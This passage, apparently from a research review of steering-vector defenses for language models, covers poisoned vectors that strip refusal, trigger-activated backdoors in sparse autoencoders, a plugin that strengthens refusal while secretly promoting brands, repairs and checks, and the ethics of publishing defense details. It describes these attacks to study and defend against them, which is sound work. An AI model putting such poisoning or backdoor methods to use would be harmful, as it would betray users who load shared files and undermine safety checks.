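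Giving unusual examples less weight in the average prevented most of this damage, except in some cases where the two traits were similar. Neither team tested this defense against the attack by Aidakhmetov and colleagues, but it would probably do less there, since small changes spread over many texts don't necessarily make any single text unusual.

### Removing the refusal component

Aidakhmetov and colleagues propose a repair that uses the same projection as directional ablation but applies it once to the steering vector instead of to the model's activations. The repaired vector is perpendicular to the refusal direction, so adding it no longer shifts the model's activations along that direction.

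Suppose activations have two dimensions, where the first measures refusal and the second measures how strongly the model leans toward Spanish. A clean Spanish vector is (0, 5). A poisoned version is (−3, 4), which has the same length but points partly away from refusal. The repair removes the −3 and leaves (0, 4). Now take a harmful prompt with the activation (4, 1):

- The clean vector moves it to (4, 6), so the refusal component stays at 4.
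- The poisoned vector moves it to (1, 5), and most of the refusal component disappears.
- The repaired vector moves it to (4, 5), which restores the refusal component and keeps four-fifths of the push toward Spanish.

The example's poisoned vector has a cosine similarity of −0.6 with the refusal direction. In the experiments, poisoned vectors averaged between −0.22 and −0.59, while clean vectors were within 0.10 of zero.

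On average, the repair closed about 82% of the gap in attack success between the poisoned and clean vectors, and it changed the advertised effect by at most 9 points. It made little difference to clean vectors, so a user could apply it to a downloaded formatting or language vector without first proving that someone had tampered with it.

A user could also reject any vector that points too far away from refusal. The researchers tested this on the lowercase vector for Llama, with an attacker who knew about the limit and designed the poisoned data to stay within it. The attacker recovered at most 9% of the original gap. The check worked well in this test, but the test covered only one combination and one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions, and an attacker might aim for one that the user doesn't measure.

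This repair doesn't suit steering defenses, because a vector that strengthens refusal is meant to point along the refusal direction, and removing that component would remove most of the defense. Someone who downloads such a file can still check that it pushes toward refusal rather than away from it.

### Vectors that weaken refusal by accident

Vectors made in good faith can have the same side effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026, *Findings* of the ACL) tested vectors for nine traits on six models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. Steering usually changed the attack success rate on plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates added, some vectors raised the rate by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

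A vector's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering toward sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect. But steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to jailbreak, and also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless requests.

Overlap with the refusal direction predicted attack success much better. Vectors that pointed away from refusal tended to raise attack success, while those that pointed along it tended to lower it. With one of the jailbreak templates, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in attack success between vectors on five of the six models. On the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it explained only 2%, but 88% with the other template. Each figure is based on just nine vectors.

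Removing the overlap reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Overlap therefore predicts the side effect well but seems to cause only part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, and that later layers can recreate some of what was removed.

The 11% to 25% figure is consistent with the 82% that Aidakhmetov and colleagues report because the two have different baselines. The 82% measures how far the repair brings a poisoned vector back to the level of a clean one, while the 11% to 25% measures how far it brings a clean vector back to the level of no steering. Repairing a poisoned file may therefore leave the user with roughly the risk of a clean file, which can be large.

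*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors developers might reasonably use can make a model answer far more harmful requests. With a vector that encourages answers in JSON, a standard data format, Llama 2 7B answered 11.5% of plain harmful requests, up from 0%. With a vector for reducing unnecessary refusals, Llama 3 8B answered 38.5%, up from 2%.

The second result is less surprising, because the team made that vector with CAST's recipe for a refusal vector and then reversed its sign. The JSON vector was unrelated to safety, and it worked as intended, raising the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% on Llama 2. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to test the steered model for safety before release and again whenever they change the vector or its strength.

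### What a refusal test can miss

If someone tampered with a refusal vector to weaken refusal, the most obvious test of the vector would expose the change. An attacker who wanted to hide a payload in a steering defense would do better to keep its effect on refusal and change some other behavior.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, built a plugin that strengthens refusal and secretly promotes brands. On Llama 3.1 8B, this plugin and an honest refusal plugin both raised refusals on safety-related questions from 84% to 98%, so testing refusal would not have distinguished them. The malicious plugin also made the model mention Coca-Cola in 97.8% of its answers to neutral consumer questions, compared with 28.9% for the honest one.

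The same team audited eight tools for making or loading steering files. None checked a digital signature or a hash (a short fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed). Four could run code hidden in a file as soon as someone loaded it. Safer file formats and scanners address hidden code, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that they don't inspect how the model behaves once the file is loaded. Yan and colleagues report that their defense, which suppresses unusual changes to activations while the model runs, cut the attack's success by 80% in the setup they tested.

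Unlike a fixed vector, a more complex steering file can stay inactive until a trigger appears. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues showed this in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break a model's activations into more interpretable features and then rebuild them, and researchers also use them for steering. By altering only the part that rebuilds the activations, they made Gemma 3 4B add a harmless extra line to its code. In the most successful test, the line appeared in 98.6% of programming tasks when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and in none when it gave 2023.

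With altered files that had no trigger, Gemma and Llama kept nearly the same scores on several standard quality measures, but Qwen scored clearly lower on one. A user who relied on those scores could easily have accepted the altered file.

Steering matrices could carry triggers too. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) uses the null-space idea behind AlphaSteer to write a backdoor into a model's weights with as little effect as possible on ordinary inputs. An AlphaSteer file would be easier to inspect, because the published formula always produces a rank-one matrix, so one with a clearly higher rank must have come from some other procedure. A rank-one matrix could still be harmful, for example if someone had reversed its sign, but testing it on a few harmful prompts would reveal that.

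*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that some steering vectors cause harmful behavior across unrelated tasks, so a user who tests a vector only on its intended subject could miss the harm.

### What users need in order to check a file

| Check | What the user needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or hash | The publisher's key or a trusted fingerprint | A file that was harmful when its maker published it |
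| Recomputing the vector | The vector, the training texts and the model | Harm that comes from the texts |
| Reading the training texts | The texts | Small changes that matter only in combination |
| Trying the advertised effect | The file and the model | Effects on other kinds of prompt |
| Measuring overlap with refusal | The vector and a refusal direction | Other refusal directions and unrelated effects |
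| Comparing answers to harmful requests with and without the file | The file and the model | Hidden triggers and unrelated effects |

These checks become harder when the maker keeps more secret. If the maker withholds the training texts, nobody else can read them or recompute the vector. If the maker builds the vector into the weights and withholds the original model, users may not be able to isolate the vector or switch it off for comparison. People who use a hosted service can test its answers but otherwise have to trust the operator.

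To measure overlap, users also need a refusal direction to compare against. On an ordinary open-weight model, they can compute one as easily as attackers can. Publishing a reference direction for such a model would help users who lack the skill or equipment to compute their own, and would barely help attackers.

The trade-off is harder for models whose makers hide the refusal direction. On a DDO model, the decoy would corrupt the user's estimate as well as the attacker's, so a vector that weakens refusal might pass the check, and the repair might remove the wrong component. The decoy would also mislead an outsider trying to poison a vector for that model, but it wouldn't prevent a vector made in good faith from weakening refusal by accident. The maker could publish the true direction so users could check against it, but attackers could then ablate it. If the maker doesn't publish it, users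 could still compare the model's answers to harmful requests with and without the file.

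## How much of a defense should its makers publish?

The makers of a steering defense can usually publish its method, code and test results with little risk. They have better reasons to hold back the undefended original model if nobody else has it, training examples that contain hazardous instructions, and the exact settings of a detector that a hosted service relies on. Research teams mostly follow this pattern already, but they differ on whether to release the defended models.

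### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose a way to judge whether publishing research helps people who misuse a technology more than people who try to prevent misuse. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing.

Whether publishing a defense helps attackers depends partly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from each other, and whether they could use it. It also depends on how easily knowledge meant for protection can help an attack, which Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability. For example, the design of a detection system can help someone avoid detection.

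Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the Goldilocks zone. Suppose 1,000 people want to remove the refusals from a newly defended model. Twenty could beat the defense on their own, 80 could do it with a published explanation, and 900 could only download a copy that someone else had modified. Publication directly helps the 80, and if one of them uploads a modified copy, it helps the 900 too. But if one of the first 20 would have uploaded a copy anyway, publication only lets the 900 get one sooner.

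Who benefits from publication depends on what is published. Shevlane and Dafoe think that a scientific insight mostly helps skilled people who had nearly reached it themselves, while code helps less skilled people and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. Computing time is rarely an obstacle to building steering defenses. AlphaSteer's matrices or DDO's decoys take a couple of minutes to build, although Russinovich needed about 30 hours to train Fool's Gold into a 31-billion-parameter model.

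Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that misuse of AI can exploit human habits that are hard to change. Faking a chief executive's voice, for example, works because people tend to trust a familiar voice on the phone. This reason applies only partly to steering defenses, because their weaknesses are technical. The makers may be able to fix a weakness in the next version, but not in the copies people have already downloaded.

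They also reject the argument that a paper does little harm because similar work exists or another team will soon publish the same thing. Instead, they say, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Papers on refusal often use the argument they reject. Muhamed and colleagues describe their repeated attack as a natural extension of public methods, and Brugere and colleagues point out that they used only published attacks. Both descriptions seem fair, but small additions to public knowledge can have a large combined effect. Muhamed and colleagues also describe how quickly people turned the discovery of the refusal direction into tutorials, and then into automated tools that need no expertise.

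### Does openness improve defenses?

Outside tests have repeatedly found weaknesses that a defense's makers missed. How much those tests could prove depended on what the makers had published.

Muhamed and colleagues tested six other defenses on Llama-3-8B using publicly available versions, so those failures can't be due to a bad reproduction. Reproduction errors could still have affected the results for the five models on which the team trained circuit breakers itself.

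Sheng and colleagues got a similarly ambiguous result when they compared AlphaSteer with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers lowered the utility score from 67.1 to 43.6 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 77.6 to 33.9 on Qwen2.5 7B, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported a loss of less than 1% in general ability. The two teams used different models and tests, so the larger drop could be a real effect of the method or the result of a poor setup.

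Missing code makes this worse. Brugere and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the papers, so when one of them did badly, readers couldn't tell how much of the failure was due to the original defense.

Casper and colleagues describe a comparable problem with data filtering, a safeguard that removes hazardous material before a model trains on it. Some studies found that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, while another found it ineffective for gpt-oss. The difference is hard to explain because developers' reports often omit how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it. Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous science of open-weight safety needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

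Openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will test a defense. DDO's code is public, but so far only its makers have reported results for it.

There is less evidence that publishing bad results protects users. Brugere and colleagues justify their report on weak defenses this way, but they didn't measure whether such reports change what anyone uses. The warning should help most before a model is released, when its developer can still choose a different defense.

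### How much does secrecy cost attackers?

Withholding a defense's details makes sense only if publishing them would save attackers real effort. Publishing usually saves little effort for attackers who have the weights, because general attacks already defeat most of the trained defenses. It can save much more for attackers who prompt a hosted service, as the attacks on JBShield showed.

Swire, a legal scholar whom Shevlane and Dafoe cite, explains why secrecy suits some defenses better than others. Flaws in public software are hard to hide, and outsiders who find them push programmers to fix the code. An army that published the location of its land mines would learn very little in return. The exact threshold in a hosted detector is more like the location of a mine, while a steering method is more like the software, because attackers can examine a released model anyway and outsiders can help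 improve the defense.

Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles and could also help detect them, as an example of the danger of sharing a detector. When Grover's makers used the detector to filter its articles, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained further on many of them. An attacker with a copy of a detector can do the same filtering, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as one reason not to make a detection system freely available.

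Benchmarks that identify poorly protected models save little effort for people who can run the attacks, since they can download a model and test it themselves. People who can't run the attacks are more likely to look for a copy that someone else has modified. A list of vulnerable models might still help the people who make those copies choose which models to modify.

Nobody can recall released weights, so attackers can exploit a weakness in old copies for as long as people keep them, whether a researcher published it or an attacker found it privately. This is a stronger reason to test a defense thoroughly before release than to keep quiet about its flaws afterward.

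### The debate over interpretability research

Steering defenses draw on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and researchers in that field have also debated what to publish. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a forum post with contributions from several researchers, discusses whether such findings could advance AI capabilities faster than safety. It recommends showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people and organizations first, and publishing the rest widely.

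The contributors disagree about how much to worry about publishing. Neel Nanda wants a large and open field, and thinks research that could directly cause harm if published is mostly not worth doing. Stephen Casper, who later led the paper on open-weight risks, suggests that it may often be best to avoid work that is too risky to publish. Nate Soares would prefer a large community that shares its results only internally and promises not to use them to advance capabilities.

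The replies show how hard that would be to organize. James Payor thought researchers were publishing too much and suggested smaller events where the organizers choose whom to invite. When asked how a trusted circle could share work across organizations, he had no better idea than keeping work inside a single research group. Another reply quotes the argument for openness that interpretability tools improve with use, as thousands of people report faults and make small changes.

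People also disagreed about the evidence. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* is about H3, a model architecture that some safety researchers saw as a capability advance resulting from interpretability. A co-author of the first post replied that the H3 paper should not change anyone's view much in either direction.

This debate is about a different danger, because learning how DDO works doesn't give anyone a more capable model. But the argument about tools still applies well, because steering defenses need different settings on different models, and more users would find more of the settings that fail.

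The advice to think about publication before starting a project also applies here, because a team can do the most to prevent misuse before it develops a method. Russinovich acknowledges that people could use his method to plant misleading behavior in a model, and that the restrictions on his own study would not stop them.

The forum post also warns that a few publishing decisions will account for most of the impact, so several harmless publications do not show that the next one will be harmless. Nearly all the evidence on steering defenses comes from models whose undefended versions were already public. We can infer little from it about what would happen if a developer published the details of a defense on a much more capable model whose undefended version is not public.

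### What four teams released

Four of the teams state what they released or why they held something back.

| Defense | Released | Withheld | Stated concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | Code and experimental details | Nothing mentioned | Someone could reverse the steering to help jailbreaks or plant a backdoor |
| DDO | Code for the defense and for testing it | Models without refusals, and fine-tuning recipes for removing safeguards | The analysis of why defenses fail could help attackers |
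| INSEP | Method, settings and benchmark results | Expanded prompt collections, defended models and attacked models | The results could help attackers choose a target |
| Fool's Gold | Code, settings and numerical scores | False answers used in training, defended models, attacked models and some attack details | False answers can contain real instructions or create new hazards |

Sheng and colleagues name a misuse of AlphaSteer and publish the code anyway, which seems reasonable because attackers have easier options.

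Muhamed and colleagues publish their tools but withhold finished models that have had refusal removed. The tools include code for testing whether a model withstands attacks that remove refusal, and such code probably has to run those attacks. A skilled reader could therefore use it to produce the kind of model they withhold. Withholding the finished models still matters for people who can only download one, who made up 900 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example.

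The policy for INSEP is harder to justify in full. Withholding the attacked models avoids adding to the thousands of unrefusing models already online. But the defended models would give attackers nothing useful, since INSEP's makers started from public models that anyone can attack directly. Without the defended models, outsiders who want to test INSEP have to train their own. If their version fails, they won't know whether the defense or their settings were at fault, a doubt that also complicates the evidence on circuit breakers.

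The team also withheld the paraphrased and translated versions of public harmful prompts that it had used to expand one training set from 1,627 prompts to 5,056. Brugere and colleagues say these versions introduce no new harmful content, so releasing them would carry little risk and would make the work easier to repeat exactly. JPMorgan Chase, the company behind the research, may have had other reasons for withholding them, because the paper says no model weights leave the company's infrastructure.

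Fool's Gold also started from public models, but Russinovich has a better reason to withhold the defended versions. Altered copies could mislead people who have never heard of the defense, whereas with the other defenses, an altered copy is just another model that answers harmful requests.

Shi and colleagues similarly withheld the direction and code for their attack on GLM-5.3-Flash but published the engineering details. Withholding them stops people who would only load a finished file, but does much less to stop those with the hardware and skill to repeat the work.

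### What each item adds and what testing needs

Makers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle still have to decide what to publish. The table compares the items they could publish by who gains from each and what outside testers would lose without it.

| Item | Who gains if it is public | What outsiders can't test without it | Alternative to full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method and equations | Other developers, and attackers facing an unfamiliar defense | Almost anything specific to the defense | A short delay while someone fixes a known flaw |
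| Code | People who could not write a working version | Whether a failure comes from the method or from a poor copy | Rarely needed |
| Ordinary training prompts | Researchers who want an exact repeat | Whether the result depends on the choice of prompts | Public prompts from the same sources |
| Hazardous training answers | Attackers who lack a source of correct instructions | Whether the false answers are false and safe | Access for vetted experts |
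| Vector or matrix for a public model | People who load the file and want to check it | Tampering and side effects | Rarely needed |
| Settings of a hosted detector | People who prompt the service | What that particular detector misses | Vetted testers, followed by new settings |
| Defended model | Ordinary users and researchers | White-box attacks on the makers' own version | Outside testing before release |
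| Undefended original that was never public | Attackers, who can skip the defense | Exactly what the defense changed | Supervised tests on the developer's computers |
| Results, including failures | Developers choosing a defense, and attackers choosing a target | Whether the makers' claims match their evidence | A short delay for flaws that someone can fix |

The method and code should normally be public. Attackers can use both, but in most of the measured cases they could already succeed without them, and outside testing is much worse when either is missing. Makers should also publish the attacks they used in their own tests. JBShield's makers did not describe theirs in detail, so Derya and Sunar had to design new ones.

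Whether to publish a detector's settings should depend on where it runs. Researchers can publish example thresholds for a public model so that others can repeat their work, and a company that adopts the method can calibrate its own and keep them private. Keeping thresholds private doesn't make a badly designed detector safe, since attackers may be able to build a close copy, but it hinders outside researchers very little because they can study the published example.

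Of all the training data, hazardous answers carry the clearest risk. Russinovich's false answers can contain real steps alongside the falsified detail. He had a model write 1,408 of them for training, and automated checks marked 8.8% as potentially more hazardous than the originals. The training answers could also help an attacker pick out false answers in the model's later output. On Qwen3-14B, a text classifier trained on many labeled answers could tell about 93% of the time which of two answers had a fatal flaw. It could not supply the missing correct information, but an attacker would know better which answers to distrust.

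Publishing a defense's training data usually adds little for an attacker. AlphaSteer's training prompts, for example, mostly repeat public questions. A collection of answers about chemical and biological hazards is an exception, because it could be dangerous even without access to the defended model.

### Can vetted testers replace the public?

Russinovich's policy is to show the full scoring rules and worked examples only to vetted researchers. He admits that nobody can exactly repeat the training or check the judgments about content without restricted material. Outsiders could still test the basic mechanism by training a model to produce a harmless marker after an attack, as Russinovich did in one experiment. That would show whether training can tie a behavior to an attack, but not whether the false answers about real hazards are convincing or safe.

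Even people with access may struggle to check such material. GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of GPT-4.1's judgments and confirmed 92% of its verdicts that an answer had a fatal flaw. But both judges came from OpenAI and could share some bias. Two attempts to use Claude models as judges failed because safety filters blocked many requests, leaving verdicts on only 64% of the answers in one attempt and 42% in the other. According to the paper's ethics appendix, the human rater in its blinded checks was an author. A separate team of experts would strengthen these checks a lot, even if it had to keep the answers confidential.

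Vetting works less well for an undefended original, because one leak ends the protection for good. If ten outside groups each had a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. A developer could reduce the risk by letting testers use the model on its computers without taking a copy. The testers could still compare the defended and undefended versions and run white-box attacks, but they would depend on the developer for access and time.

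The defended model needs outside testing before its release, while the developer can still change it. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment as a way to do this. A developer first gives people partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and then adjusts the safeguards or the release plan. To test a steering defense, at least some of these early users need to be able to read and change the activations and weights. Users who can only send prompts may find jailbreaks, but they can't discover whether ablation removes the refusals.

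Staging can also fail because someone else builds the withheld item. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 over concerns that people would use it to mass-produce convincing text, and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding part of the work was futile. Because rebuilding a large model costs far more than computing a refusal direction, a developer that withholds an undefended original is in a stronger position, but only until another developer releases an equally capable model.

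### Reporting flaws when nobody can patch the copies

Computer security researchers who find a flaw tend to warn the software's maker before they tell the public, which gives the maker time to protect people. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this temporary secrecy works well because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully fixes the flaw, and many users receive it automatically.

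Locks are a less encouraging comparison. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He said no simple countermeasure short of replacing the master-key system fully prevented this. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, because building owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand.

Downloaded weights are even harder to fix than locks, because a building owner wants a better lock, while someone who removes a model's refusals has no reason to install a safer version. Coordinated disclosure therefore can't fix the flaw in a copy an attacker already has, but it can help other people.

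- **Developers who have not yet released their model** can fix the defense or replace it. For them, an early private warning is as useful as it is for a software maker.
- **Companies that host a model** can change a detector or switch to another defense on their own servers, even if the underlying weights stay the same.
- **People who load shared steering files** can stop using a tampered one. They want the protection, so a public warning helps them, provided that it reaches them.

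Platforms that host models could pass such warnings on and take down bad files. According to Muhamed and colleagues, a 2025 draft on misuse risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives hosting platforms and other distributors a role in monitoring and mitigation. Platforms can also offer a newer version of a model by default, but they can't update or remove copies that people have already saved or moved to other sites.

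How long to delay publication should depend on what someone can do with the time. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who rebuilt GPT-2, says delays for software flaws are often only about a month. A company might need that long to change and test a detector, and a developer close to releasing a model might need longer to train a new defense. If the only affected copies are already on attackers' computers, waiting protects nobody, and other developers might adopt a defense that doesn't work in the meantime.
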